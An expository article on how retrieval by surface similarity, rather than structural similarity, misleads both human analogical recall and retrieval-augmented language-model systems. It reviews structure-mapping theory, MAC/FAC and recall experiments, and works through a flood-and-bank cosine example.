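# How retrieval by surface similarity misleads reasoning systems

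## What is the difference between surface similarity and structural similarity?

Analogical reasoning means using one situation to draw conclusions about another that works in the same way. People do this when they meet a new problem and think back to an old one. Many computer systems now do something similar. Before a language model answers, a search program finds the closest matches in a store of earlier texts or tasks and passes them to the model. The conclusion depends a good deal on which earlier case is retrieved, whether by a person or a search program.

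Cases have *surface similarity* when they share objects, wording, setting or topic. They have *structural similarity* when they share relations between their parts, such as the same causal pattern, procedure or proof technique. The two often occur together. When one past case shares a new problem's surface features and another shares its structure, people tend to recall the first, although the second would help them more.

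### A river, a drain and a bank

Suppose a town wants to protect itself from flooding. Its problem, the target, is a causal chain in which rain raises a river and the river floods the town. A store of past cases holds two entries.

The drain case has the same nouns, but in it one cause has two separate effects. Rain raises the river and also floods the town through its drains. The stored lesson is that holding back the river does not help, because the floodwater did not come from the river. The bank case has different nouns. A loan default makes a bank fail, and the bank's failure makes a market collapse. The stored lesson is that rescuing the bank saves the market.

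A very simple search could represent each case by counting its contents. Every causal link counts as one "cause", whatever the verb, and each of the three main nouns counts once.

| Case | cause | rain | river | town | default | bank | market | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Drain case | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
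| Bank case | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The score in the last column is the *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here every list has length √(4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = √7, so the divisor is always 7. The drain case shares everything with the target and scores (4 + 1 + 1 + 1)/7 = 1. The bank case shares only the two causes and scores 4/7.

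So the search picks the drain case, which has a perfect score but the wrong lesson for the target. In the target, the water reaches the town by way of the river, so a levee that blocks this middle link would work. The bank case has the right lesson but a lower score. (Counting a noun every time a link involves it gives 0.90 for the drain case and 0.40 for the bank case, so the order stays the same.) The bank case is an *analogue* of the target, meaning a stored case with the same structure, whatever its surface. The drain case is a *near-miss*, which closely resembles the target on the surface but needs a different solution.

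The counting method simplifies one that Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994), in *MAC/FAC*, built into a computer model of human memory. Their "content vectors" list how often each relation or attribute occurs in a description, and they point out that a score computed from these lists ignores how the relations connect. The counts show that there are two causes, but not what causes what.

Modern search programs capture much more than word counts, so 1.00 and 0.57 don't predict how they behave. How far the example applies to them needs testing. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, give one reason to take the worry seriously. They tested language models on sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in other words, and a distractor that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. For "A motorcycle is parked inside of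 a building", the paraphrase has the building containing the motorcycle, and the distractor has the motorcycle outside. A model succeeds if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Two models trained to compare texts were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but struggled when it changed only an attribute or a relation. These are single sentences, though, and telling "inside" from "outside" is a simpler task than finding a bank failure that works like a flood.

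### Attributes, relations and systems of relations

The standard vocabulary for what the counts leave out comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, describes a situation as a set of objects and a set of statements about them, and sorts the statements by what they apply to:

- An *object attribute* applies to one object: YELLOW(sun).
- A *first-order relation* holds between two or more objects: REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun).
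- A *higher-order relation* holds between statements: CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)], which means that x hitting y made y hit z.

In structure-mapping theory, an analogy carries knowledge from a familiar situation (the base) to the one that needs explaining (the target). The reasoner pairs objects in the base with objects in the target, drops their attributes and tries to keep the relations between them. Someone who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet, then concludes that the electron goes round the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. In Gentner's arithmetical example, the analogy 3:6::2:4 is no better than 3:6::200:400, even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "twice as great" matters.

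But two situations can share any number of relations, and most of them are useless. In the analogy between the solar system and the atom, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner explains this by the *systematicity principle*: a relation that belongs to a connected system of relations is more likely to carry over than an isolated one. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another. If the planet were heavier than the sun, for example, the sun would orbit the planet. Temperature doesn't carry over because it isn't part of that system.

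The principle concerns only form and has no special rule favouring causes. A listener told that heat is like water could carry over the fact that a vessel holds water and has a lid, or the fact that puncturing a full vessel makes the water flow out. Under the principle, the listener prefers the second fact because a higher-order relation connects its parts.

Later work made the matching rules stricter. In *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, Gentner and Markman (1997) require each object to match at most one other (one-to-one correspondence). They also require that when two relations match, the things they relate match too (parallel connectivity). In their example, 1:3::3:9, the two 3s are identical, but matching them is a mistake because the first is the larger number in its pair and the second is the smaller.

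These rules distinguish the two stored cases. If the rain, river and town in the target are paired with those in the drain case, the first link matches, because rain raises the river in both. The second link doesn't match, because the river floods the town in the target but the rain floods it in the drain case. No other pairing works, because the target is a chain, whose middle object is both an effect and a cause, and the drain case is a fork, which has no such object. The bank case matches the target at every link, with the default corresponding to the rain, the bank to the river and the market to the town.

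In Gentner's notation, the target contains CAUSE[RAISE(rain, river), FLOOD(river, town)]. The drain case contains RAISE(rain, river) and FLOOD(rain, town), but neither event causes the other.

The theory requires identical relations, but "raise" and "break" are different. To solve this, Forbus and colleagues reduce concepts to simpler ones, so that "bestow" and "bequeath" both become, roughly, "give". Writing every verb in the river example as "cause" likewise makes the relations identical. Structural similarity holds between descriptions of cases, so it depends on how someone or something has described them. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, note that a person who has stored the solar system as a system bound by gravity may find it harder to connect with the atom than a person who has stored it as a system with a central force.

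### Four kinds of match

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, used these distinctions to write stories for memory experiments. In one, a hunter shoots at Karla, an old hawk, and misses because his arrows have no feathers. Karla offers him some of hers, and he is so grateful that he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The researchers wrote four partner stories that all share this story's first-order relations, meaning events such as attacking, giving and promising. The partner stories differ in whether they also share its kinds of object and its higher-order relations, which here means the plot. The right-hand column applies the same scheme to the flooded town.

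| Kind of match | Same objects? | Same higher-order relations? | Partner for Karla's story | Partner for the river chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Yes | Yes | An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who shot and missed; he promises to leave eagles alone | A storm swells a stream, and the stream swamps a village |
| Surface match | Yes | No | An eagle gives feathers in return for a promise of safety; the sportsman later shoots her with a bolt that carries them | The drain case |
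| Analogy | No | Yes | A country survives a badly aimed missile attack and offers to sell its attacker computers; the attacker promises peace | The bank case |
| First-order match only | No | No | A country sells a computer in return for a promise of peace; the buyer later attacks with missiles that the computer guides | A default breaks a bank, and the same default sinks a market directly |

The meaning of "surface match" changed between 1983 and 1993. In 1983, Gentner described "mere appearance" matches, which share attributes but no relations, as when a sunflower looks like the sun. Few people would use a sunflower to reason about the sun. The surface matches of 1993, such as the drain case, share events as well as objects and differ only in how the events are connected, so they are far more plausible as guides.

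These categories have no sharp boundaries between them. Gentner (2025) points out in *Analogy* that in ordinary life, things that look alike often work alike, so a search by surface similarity often retrieves a literal similarity and does no harm. Problems arise when the store contains a near-miss, or when the only analogue is in another field.

### The stages of using a past case

Transferring knowledge from an old case to a new one takes more than finding the old case. Gentner and colleagues list up to six steps, and four of them matter most here.

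*Retrieve.* Something in the new problem brings an old case to mind.

In the *mapping* step, the reasoner pairs the parts of the two cases and carries over whatever the old case has and the new one lacks. From the bank case, the town infers that protecting the middle link protects the end of the chain. Such new conclusions may be true or false. Gentner and Markman call them candidate inferences and insist that they are guesses to be checked separately.

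The reasoner evaluates whether the inference holds. Gentner gives three tests: the pairing must be consistent, the inference must not contradict what is known about the target, and it should bear on the reasoner's goal, if there is one. For the town, the second test means checking whether water also enters by another route.

*Adapt.* A central bank's emergency loan is no use against a river. The town has to turn "rescue the bank" into "build a levee".

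The steps need not run in this order. Gentner and colleagues put adaptation before evaluation, and Petersen and colleagues stress that the processes can overlap and depend on one another. Distinguishing the steps still matters because different kinds of similarity can govern each one. For example, surface similarity can dominate which cases a person retrieves, even if that person would judge two cases by their structure when seeing them side by side.

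Computer scientists arrived at a similar list of steps. In case-based reasoning, an older branch of artificial intelligence, a program solves new problems using a library of solved ones. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025) traces the usual cycle of retrieve, reuse, revise and retain to Aamodt and Plaza in 1994. Reuse is roughly what psychologists call mapping, and revision is roughly adaptation. Retention adds the new solution to the library.

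### Where the stages occur in a system built on a language model

Most current systems retrieve with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that a program can compare them by calculation. *Vector embeddings*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes two models whose lists contain 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. Unlike the counts in the river example, a single number in an embedding doesn't stand for "rain" or "cause". The model has learned from a great deal of text how to place related passages near each other. The comparison still works the same way. The program computes the cosine between the embedding of the query and the embedding of every stored text, sorts the results and returns the top few. Because OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, the program can skip the division and just multiply and add.

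In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the program then adds the retrieved texts to the language model's prompt before the model answers. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, describe this as separating computation from storage, with the model doing the reasoning and an outside store holding the knowledge. The store is easy to update, unlike the model's parameters. Interference from irrelevant material is one of the drawbacks they list.

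RAG often supplies facts, such as last week's results or a company's rules, but it can also supply a *worked example*, a solved problem placed in the prompt as a guide to solving a new one. Structural similarity matters more for worked examples than for facts. A passage about a river probably helps answer a factual question about that river, but a solved problem about the same river helps with a new problem only if the solution transfers.

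*Agent memory* applies the idea to agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, for instance by operating software. The store holds the agent's own past tasks, procedures or lessons, and the system searches it when a new task arrives. Some entries are trajectories, the record of observations and actions in one task. Others are more compact, such as those in the skill library Liang and colleagues describe, where each entry is runnable code filed under the embedding of a short description of what the code does. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) argues that most work on learning from cases still uses old cases as examples in the prompt, and proposes storing the lessons drawn from them instead. A lesson may leave out some of the misleading detail of the original case, but the system still has to find the right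 lesson.

In a basic system of this kind, cosine ranking handles only one of the four stages, retrieval. Unless a designer adds a separate step, mapping, evaluation and adaptation are left to the language model as it writes its answer, and nothing in the basic design makes the model do them. Some designers do add components. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) describes an agent that puts cases through a five-part quality filter, and an earlier system, Memento, that learns from experience which cases to select.

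For the flooded town, a basic system that ranked cases by these counts would give the model the town's question and an account of a flood in which holding back the river failed. If the model compares the two link by link, it can find that the causes differ and set the old case aside. If it applies the old lesson directly, it will advise against the levee. Either way, the search has not returned the bank case, so even careful mapping cannot use it.

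## Do people recall the cases that would help them?

People often fail to recall a helpful case, even when it is in their memory. The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to send several weak beams from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

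In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave this problem to students, some of whom had just read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. According to Gentner and colleagues, about 10% of people normally find the solution unaided, and about 30% found it after reading the story. When the experimenters told students that the story might be relevant, about 75% found it.

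The hint mentioned neither beams nor directions, so it could only help students who still remembered the story. Most of them evidently did, and they could also map it onto the tumour. Before the hint, the problem was access, because the story had either not come to mind or not seemed relevant. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) describe it as common for people to miss an analogy that they can readily apply once someone points it out.

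The 30% figure may overstate how many students used the story unprompted. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, subtract the 10% who would have solved the problem anyway, which leaves about 20% who may have done so. Those students also saw the problem right after the story, and some may have guessed that the experimenters meant the two to go together. When Spencer and Weisberg put a delay or a change of setting between the story and the problem, they found no transfer.

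Mark Keane repeated the experiment to address a possible objection to the analogy, which is that the general is protecting his own troops while the doctor is protecting the tissue around the target. He got much the same result. He also found that people recalled an earlier story about a surgeon far more often than the one about the general, but mapped both onto the doctor's problem equally well once they had the stories in front of them.

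### Karla the hawk

A problem-solving test cannot easily show whether a person failed to recall a story or recalled it and dismissed it. In their 1993 experiments, Gentner and colleagues therefore asked people what a new story reminded them of, rather than giving them a problem to solve.

In Experiment 1, 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read 32 short stories, including the one about Karla the hawk and 14 fillers. About a week later they read 18 new stories, each written to match one of the 18 that weren't fillers, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. A third of the new stories were surface matches, a third were analogies and a third shared only the separate events, or first-order relations. The researchers used synonyms to avoid repeating words, so Karla's hunter with his bow and arrows became a sportsman with a crossbow and bolts. Two judges scored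 the recalled stories without knowing which kind of match had prompted them.

The students then rated each pair of stories for soundness, from 1 to 5. A match was sound if a reader could predict much of the second story from the first. The table shows the results and those of two follow-up experiments.

| Kind of match | Exp. 1: recalled | Exp. 1: soundness | Exp. 2: recalled | Exp. 2: soundness | Exp. 3: recalled | Exp. 3: soundness |
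|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | – | – | 56% | 4.41 | 62% | 4.16 |
| Surface match | 78% | 2.80 | 53% | 2.70 | 52% | 2.38 |
| Analogy | 44% | 4.40 | 12% | 4.16 | 7% | 3.85 |
| First-order match only | 25% | 2.74 | 9% | 2.58 | – | – |
| Objects only | – | – | – | – | 17% | 1.76 |

In Experiment 1, students recalled the original story far more often from a surface match than from an analogy, although they thought the analogies much sounder. Across the story pairs, soundness and recall were essentially uncorrelated.

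The instructions for rating soundness in that experiment had warned against "superficial" resemblances, which might have pushed the ratings towards structure. Experiment 2 removed the warning, used separate groups of raters and added a literal similarity condition, in which both the objects and the plot match. The soundness ratings hardly changed. Among the 36 students who did the recall task, shared objects raised recall from around 10% to over 50%, while a shared plot made no significant difference.

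People also did not simply recall the stories they found most similar overall. Another group rated the analogies higher in general similarity (4.09) than the surface matches (3.40). People notice a shared plot when they see two stories side by side, but it does little to help them recall a story that isn't in front of them.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Recall of analogies fell from 44% in the first experiment to 12% in the second, which used students from the University of Illinois and slightly revised stories. But the three kinds of match used in both experiments stayed in the same order.

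Experiment 3 tested whether shared structure could still explain why surface matches prompt recall. Someone reading about one country invading another may fill in the usual causes of war, and those imagined causes, rather than the surface details, may retrieve the earlier story. If so, stories that share objects but no events should be poor reminders. The researchers wrote objects-only matches to test this. For an original about two small countries and their warlike neighbour, the match described three countries that competed for tourists until a hurricane bankrupted them all. These matches still prompted recall more often than analogies did, at 17% against 7%. Surface matches, which share events as well as objects, reached 52%, so objects alone account for only part of their advantage.

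Experiment 4 tested whether the students had failed to take in the plots or had forgotten them within the week. New students read the same originals and, a week later, chose which of two new stories better matched one they had read. When both options shared the original's objects and events, students chose the one with the matching plot 82% of the time, so they must have had the plots in memory. A second group chose between an analogy and a first-order match, neither of which shared the original's objects. They picked the analogy 55% of the time, no better than chance. They had presumably stored the same plots but could not recall them when the new story had different objects.

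### When the wrong case comes to mind

Recalling an unhelpful story does no harm in a memory test, but it can lead to a wrong answer when people are solving a problem. According to Gentner and colleagues, Brian Ross showed this in 1984 by teaching people six principles of probability, each through a problem with its own story line, such as a drunk and his keys. Each test problem had a story line that people had seen with the right principle, one they had seen with a different principle, or a new one. Compared with a new story line, one seen with the right principle improved performance, and one seen with a different principle lowered it.

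This is close to what psychologists call *negative transfer*, which is worse performance with a recalled case than without one. Ross's baseline was an unfamiliar story line, though, which could still have reminded people of something. In later work, Ross separated recall from use and found that a shared story line strongly affected whether people thought of the earlier problem but had little effect on whether they then applied its principle correctly.

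But structural similarity can also help people recall a useful case. Holyoak and Koh tested students whose psychology textbook had explained the tumour problem and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to a laboratory and received a problem about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser would fuse the filament but shatter the glass, and a weak one would do neither. With no hint, 81% of the 21 students proposed using several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of students from classes with other textbooks. Most of those who failed could not solve the tumour problem either, so they had probably never learned its solution.

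A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, but the light-bulb and tumour problems also match closely in structure. To separate the two influences, Holyoak and Koh ran a second experiment that reversed the roles, with the light bulb as the story and the tumour as the problem. Some versions of the story changed the surface by replacing the laser with ultrasound. Some changed the structure by giving a different reason for using several beams. In these versions, no single machine was powerful enough and the fragile glass was no longer an obstacle, whereas in the tumour problem a strong beam exists but would do harm.

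| Version of the light-bulb story | Solved the tumour problem before a hint | Solved it before or after a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing the surface features and changing the structure hurt performance about equally. After the hint, changing the surface no longer mattered (68% for the laser versions, 64% for ultrasound), but changing the structure still did (78% for fragile glass, 54% for weak machines). To explain this, Holyoak and Koh propose that each shared feature, whether surface or structural, adds some activation to a stored case, and that people recall the case when the total is high enough.

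This result looks milder than the one from Karla's story, and the methods may explain part of the difference. People solving a problem may recall a case, judge it useless and never mention it, so solution rates depend on both recall and evaluation. Gentner and colleagues suspect that this makes recall look more sensitive to structure than it is. The comparison also rests on one problem and one change of each kind, and nobody can say whether swapping a laser for ultrasound is a larger or smaller change than swapping one constraint for another.

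Knowledge of the subject helps people both recall useful cases and reject misleading ones. In 1988, Laura Novick gave novice and expert mathematics students a set of worked problems that included an analogue and a near-miss, then a new problem to solve. The experts were more likely than the novices to recall the analogue. Like the novices, they often recalled the near-miss first, but they rejected it more quickly. Novices may lack the knowledge to do this. Stephen Reed found in 1987 that people sometimes rated a mathematical problem with a similar surface but a different solution as more useful than a true analogue, so people don't always judge well even when both cases are in front of them.

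### The case for recall by structure

Several researchers think these experiments underestimate people. Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist who had observed molecular biologists using analogies in their laboratories, argued that passively reading stories for an experiment produces shallow memories. Someone pursuing a goal that matters to them would think harder about the situation and so store more of its structure.

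Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar tried to recreate those conditions in an experiment by asking people to produce their own analogies. As Raynal, Clément and colleagues (2026) describe the task in *Bridging the “retrieval gap”*, participants imagined that a non-profit organisation had hired them to persuade the public and the government that a political strategy was right or wrong. Most of their analogies came from outside politics and economics.

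This shows that people can produce distant analogies, but not necessarily that they recall them. A participant might invent a comparison on the spot, or might know few political cases and many from elsewhere. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino (2015) addressed both problems by using episodes from popular films, which let them tell which cases a participant had in memory. They found that surface similarity still had a strong influence. Olguín and colleagues later found a similar effect in everyday memories. The theft of a bicycle was more likely to remind people of another stolen vehicle than of a stolen password, although all of these are thefts.

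But the stolen vehicle shares both the surface and the structure of the bicycle case, so we can't tell from its success which similarity was responsible. Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020) compared the two kinds of similarity in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?* Participants read several stories, then a new one that shared only its surface with one of them and only its structure with another. In three experiments, the new story reminded participants more often of the one that shared its structure.

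Raynal, Clément and Sander (2024), in *The role of surface and structural similarities*, attribute the contradiction with the Karla the hawk results to the materials used in the older studies. In both Karla's story and its surface match, a bird makes a deal with a hunter to avoid being killed, and the stories differ mainly in how the deal turns out. On this view, people recalled the "surface" match partly because it also shared much of the story's structure.

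The 2024 study used short video clips to come closer to real experience. In one clip, a guest at a birthday party finds a hair on her slice of cake, gives the slice to someone else and takes the last clean one. The six clips that participants had already watched included a structural match, in which a student passes a wobbly chair to a classmate and keeps the last good one, and a surface match, in which a couple blows out candles on their anniversary cake. Of the 113 people who reported exactly one earlier clip, 72% named the structural match and 19% the surface match.

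The cake was a strong enough cue to prompt recall. When the researchers replaced the structural match with a clip of the same actors doing something unrelated, 88% of those who reported a single clip named the one with the anniversary cake. The result also held with nine earlier clips instead of six (82% against 10%).

These differences are large, but the conditions made remembering easy. Participants had to remember a handful of clips for a few minutes, while Karla's readers had to remember 32 stories for a week. The researchers also told participants who recalled several clips to report only the best match. Gentner and colleagues had given a similar instruction, but each of their new stories had only one partner in memory. Here, a person who thought of both the cake and the chair would have had to choose between them by evaluating the matches, and nobody disputes that structure is important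 in evaluation. Only seven people in the first experiment reported both clips, but that doesn't show how many had thought of both.

In the 2026 study, Raynal and colleagues avoided the small store by drawing on people's own lives. They gave students five brief anecdotes and asked for any memory each one evoked. In the first experiment, the anecdotes paired everyday patterns with their usual settings, such as pretending to like a sweater received as a present. The 133 students reported 502 memories, of which 319 shared both the pattern and the setting, and only 59 shared the full pattern without the setting.

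The second experiment replaced the sweater with a pen and a daily fitness resolution with a resolution to knit, among other changes, so few memories could match both the pattern and the setting. Of 311 memories from 81 students, 211 shared only the pattern and 16 only the setting. The researchers confirmed with other participants that the new pairings were rarer in real life. They did not measure how many memories the students had of pens or knitting compared with unwanted presents and broken resolutions. Some of the difference may therefore arise because the students had more memories of one kind than the other, which is the old objection to Blanchette and Dunbar.

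### What could reconcile the results

One proposal is that people recall by structure when they already have a concept for it, and by surface when they don't. Almost everyone has a category for making excuses or breaking resolutions, but few people have one for "several weak forces converging on a target". *Content or form?*, a University of Geneva press release about a 2025 review by Raynal and Sander of around a hundred studies, states this rule and calls it the end of the debate. The pattern is plausible, but the reviewers are a party to the dispute, and the rule does not explain Karla's story by itself. Gratitude and betrayal are familiar enough, yet readers of those stories still recalled by surface.

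How deeply people process a case could also matter. In one study that Gentner and colleagues report, people recalled more proverbs by their meaning after writing out that meaning than after only reading the proverbs or rating how clever they were. In another, students who had trained intensively in a programming language could recall structurally similar problems despite competition from near-misses. Effort during recall may have a similar effect. Rivas and Trench found that when people were generating hypotheses about a situation, which requires sustained thought, a surface match in memory did not make the analogue harder to retrieve.

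The two sides disagree most directly about the choice of materials. *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, Minervino's reply to the 2020 study, describes two experiments in which distant analogues competed with surface matches designed to share no structure with the new story. People recalled the surface matches more often than the distant analogues when the surface matches shared both objects and first-order relations with the new story. With weaker surface matches, the difference disappeared. Raynal and colleagues respond that the surface matches recalled more often still had some structure in common with the new story, such as a person with little money who has to pay for repairs.

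Part of the dispute is about whether shared events count as surface or structure. Gentner treats two stories with the same events in a different causal arrangement as only a surface match, while the Geneva group holds that they already share some structure. The findings conflict less once the kinds of match are described separately. Cases that share both surface and structure are the easiest to recall. Cases that share objects and events, but not the way the events connect, can be recalled more often than distant analogues. Cases that share only a prop or a setting tend to be recalled less often than an analogue with a familiar plot, although in the 1993 experiments they were recalled slightly more often than the analogues.

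A near-miss like the drain case shares both objects and events with the new problem, so the experiments with anniversary cakes offer little reassurance about such cases. The experiments do suggest that a planner who already had a category such as "protect the middle link of a chain" would be more likely to think of the bank.

### Comparing two cases

People can form such a category by comparing two analogous cases. In a 1983 study, Gick and Holyoak had students read two stories with the convergence solution, one about the fortress and one about putting out a fire, and describe how they were alike. These students solved the tumour problem more often than students who had read only one story. Catrambone and Holyoak found that people recalled analogues better when they had to compare the two stories, but not when they merely read both.

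In those studies, people made the comparison before they saw the problem. *Reviving Inert Knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a comparison could also help people recall cases they had stored in memory long before. The test used contingent contracts, which are agreements whose terms depend on a future event. For example, two negotiators who disagree about next year's sales can tie the price to actual sales.

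The first experiment involved 124 management consultants with about 15 years of work experience on average. All of them read two short negotiations that ended in contingent contracts. Sixty-four described the parallels between the two cases, and 60 answered questions about each case separately. Everyone then had to think of an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience. Of those who had compared the cases, 63% recalled an analogy and 20% came up with a shallow match, against 42% and 40% of the others.

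The consultants then negotiated in pairs over a new case in which a contingent contract was the best solution. Such a contract was reached by 59% of the pairs who had compared the earlier cases and 33% of the other pairs.

Comparison also helped in an experiment with 36 accounting students, who had far less business experience. Of the 19 who compared the cases, 14 recalled a full example of a contingent contract, but only 5 of the 17 who did not compare them did so. A third experiment, with 50 business students, added a second principle, the trade-off, in which each side gives up what it values less. It also added a group who read only one case. On a scale from 0 to 2, recalled examples scored 1.08 on average after comparison. Without it they scored 0.50, whether people had read one case or two.

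A consultant could have made up a convincing example instead of remembering one, so Experiment 4 controlled which cases people had to remember. Seventy-three undergraduates read seven negotiations, including one contingent contract and two near-misses that resembled the later cases on the surface. After half an hour of other tasks, they read two new contingent contracts and tried to recall the best match from the first set. Of those who compared the two new cases, 27% recalled the earlier contingent contract, against only 6% of the others, even though the others had two chances, one after each new case. In the comparison group, 30% recalled a near-miss, against 78% of the others, but this difference is harder to interpret because the others had twice as many chances.

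The fifth experiment used the tumour problem again. First, 227 students spent about 25 minutes on five cases, the second of which was the fortress story. They then received the tumour problem and an analogous problem about fighting an oil-well fire. Of those who compared the two problems, 31% solved the tumour problem, against 5% of those who took them one at a time. This is weaker evidence about recall than it appears, because only the comparison group learned that a single strategy would solve both problems, and the two groups were about equally likely to say that the fortress story had come to mind (18% and 14%). Some of the gain may have come from students working out the solution without recalling the story.

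Comparing two cases improved people's recall of cases from years earlier, which they had stored before making the comparison, so comparison must do more than teach people to notice structure in future cases. Gentner and colleagues conclude that it produces a *schema*, a description that keeps the relations the two cases share and drops most of the details specific to either. A person who searches memory with a schema has fewer surface details to match against the wrong cases.

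The counts from the flood example illustrate this effect. Suppose the town's planners compare their problem with a causal chain from a different field and keep only what the two have in common, which the counts record as two causes and no nouns. The cosine between this schema and the bank case is 4/(2 × √7) = 0.76, up from 0.57 for the full description of the flood. For the drain case, the near-miss, it falls from 1.00 to 0.76. The two cases are now tied because the chain and the fork have the same number of causes. A person's schema can also include how the causes connect.

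People seldom compare cases unless someone asks them to. In the consultants' experiment, the two cases were on consecutive pages, and readers spent about 45 minutes on the materials. Only 17% of those who were not told to compare the cases made any link between them in writing.

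## Why would a memory or a search engine favour surface similarity?

Aligning two cases brings out their shared structure, but it is too slow for comparing a new problem with every case in a large memory. Comparing two content vectors, which are lists of counts, is much faster. On an IBM workstation of the early 1990s, Forbus and colleagues' program took about 0.002 seconds to compare two vectors. Aligning two full descriptions took between 1 and 11 seconds, and about 4 on average. At those speeds, searching a million stored cases would take 33 minutes with vectors and 46 days with full alignment.

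Aligning structures still takes more work per case than matching surface features, even though computers are much faster now. A program has to consider pairing each causal link in one case with each link in the other, then work out which pairings fit together. Two cases with two links each have four possible pairings, and two cases with 20 links each have 400.

People also seem to take longer to compare structure than to compare words. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, in *Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, describe an experiment in which Ratcliff and McKoon asked people whether they had seen a sentence before. Those who had read "Helen attracted Jeff" could quickly reject a sentence made of new words, such as "Andrew accosted Mary", but needed about 700 milliseconds to reject "Jeff attracted Helen".

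### How MAC/FAC searches a memory

A common engineering solution is to run a quick test on everything and a slower one on whatever passes. MAC/FAC, a model of human memory built by Forbus and colleagues, works this way. Its two stages, MAC and FAC, are named after the phrase "many are called but few are chosen".

1. Each stored case has a structured description and a content vector, which the program scales to length 1.
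2. When a new problem arrives, MAC computes its content vector and takes the dot product with every stored vector, which for vectors of length 1 is the same as the cosine.
3. MAC keeps the case with the highest score and any others that score within 10% of it.
4. FAC aligns each of these cases with the new problem, using a program called the structure-mapping engine. The engine pairs statements that have the same relation, combines the pairings that are consistent with each other and scores the result. Relations that belong to a connected system earn extra credit.
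5. FAC returns the case with the best alignment and any others within 10% of it, along with the candidate inferences that each one suggests.

In the flood example, the target, the drain case and the bank case each contain two causal links, so the "cause" entries contribute 2 × 2 = 4 to the target's dot product with either stored case. That 4 is also the number of ways to pair a link in the target with a link in the stored case. Two of these pairings are compatible in the bank case and together align the whole chain, but no two are compatible in the drain case. The dot product counts the pairings without checking their compatibility, so it takes little computation but cannot distinguish a chain from a fork.

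On the simple counts, the drain case scored 1.00 and the bank case 0.57. MAC's cut-off would be 0.90, so only the drain case would reach FAC. FAC can reject a bad candidate but cannot recover a good one that MAC has dropped, so the structure-mapping engine would never receive the bank case, even though it could have aligned both of that case's links.

### How well the model matches human recall

Forbus and colleagues tested MAC/FAC on the stories about Karla the hawk and others like them. They translated nine of the 20 story sets into formal descriptions by hand. In one simulation, the memory held four variants of each story, 36 in all, and the nine original stories served as the new problems. In another, they removed the literally similar variants from the memory. The table gives the average number of stories per new problem that passed each stage.

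| Kind of match in memory | All variants: passed MAC | All variants: passed FAC | No literal similarities: passed MAC | No literal similarities: passed FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | 0.78 | 0.78 | – | – |
| Surface match | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Analogy | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| First-order match only | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Story from another set | 1.33 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

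The final results followed the same order as human recall, with literal similarities first, then surface matches, analogies and first-order matches. Each new problem had exactly one analogy in memory. In the first simulation, MAC dropped two thirds of these analogies before any structural comparison, and FAC rejected only a third of the rest. FAC usually ranks an analogy above a surface match, but MAC had often already dropped the analogy.

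However, the program matches people only in the order of the retrieval rates, not in the rates themselves. In a third simulation, which was closer to the students' task, MAC/FAC retrieved the original story 67% of the time when given an analogy, compared with 12% for people. The program had only 18 stories in memory, no week's delay and none of a person's other memories. Forbus and colleagues therefore treated the order as their test and checked how much it depended on the 10% cut-offs. The human order appeared when MAC kept everything within 10% to 20% of the best score and FAC used a cut-off of at least 10%. If either cut-off was as strict as 1%, the program never retrieved an analogy. If both were loose, it retrieved more analogies than people do, and then irrelevant stories as well.

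Keeping the bank case would take a MAC cut-off of about 43%. A designer who wanted useful results could choose that cut-off and accept the extra alignments, but Forbus and colleagues were trying to reproduce human memory, including its mistakes.

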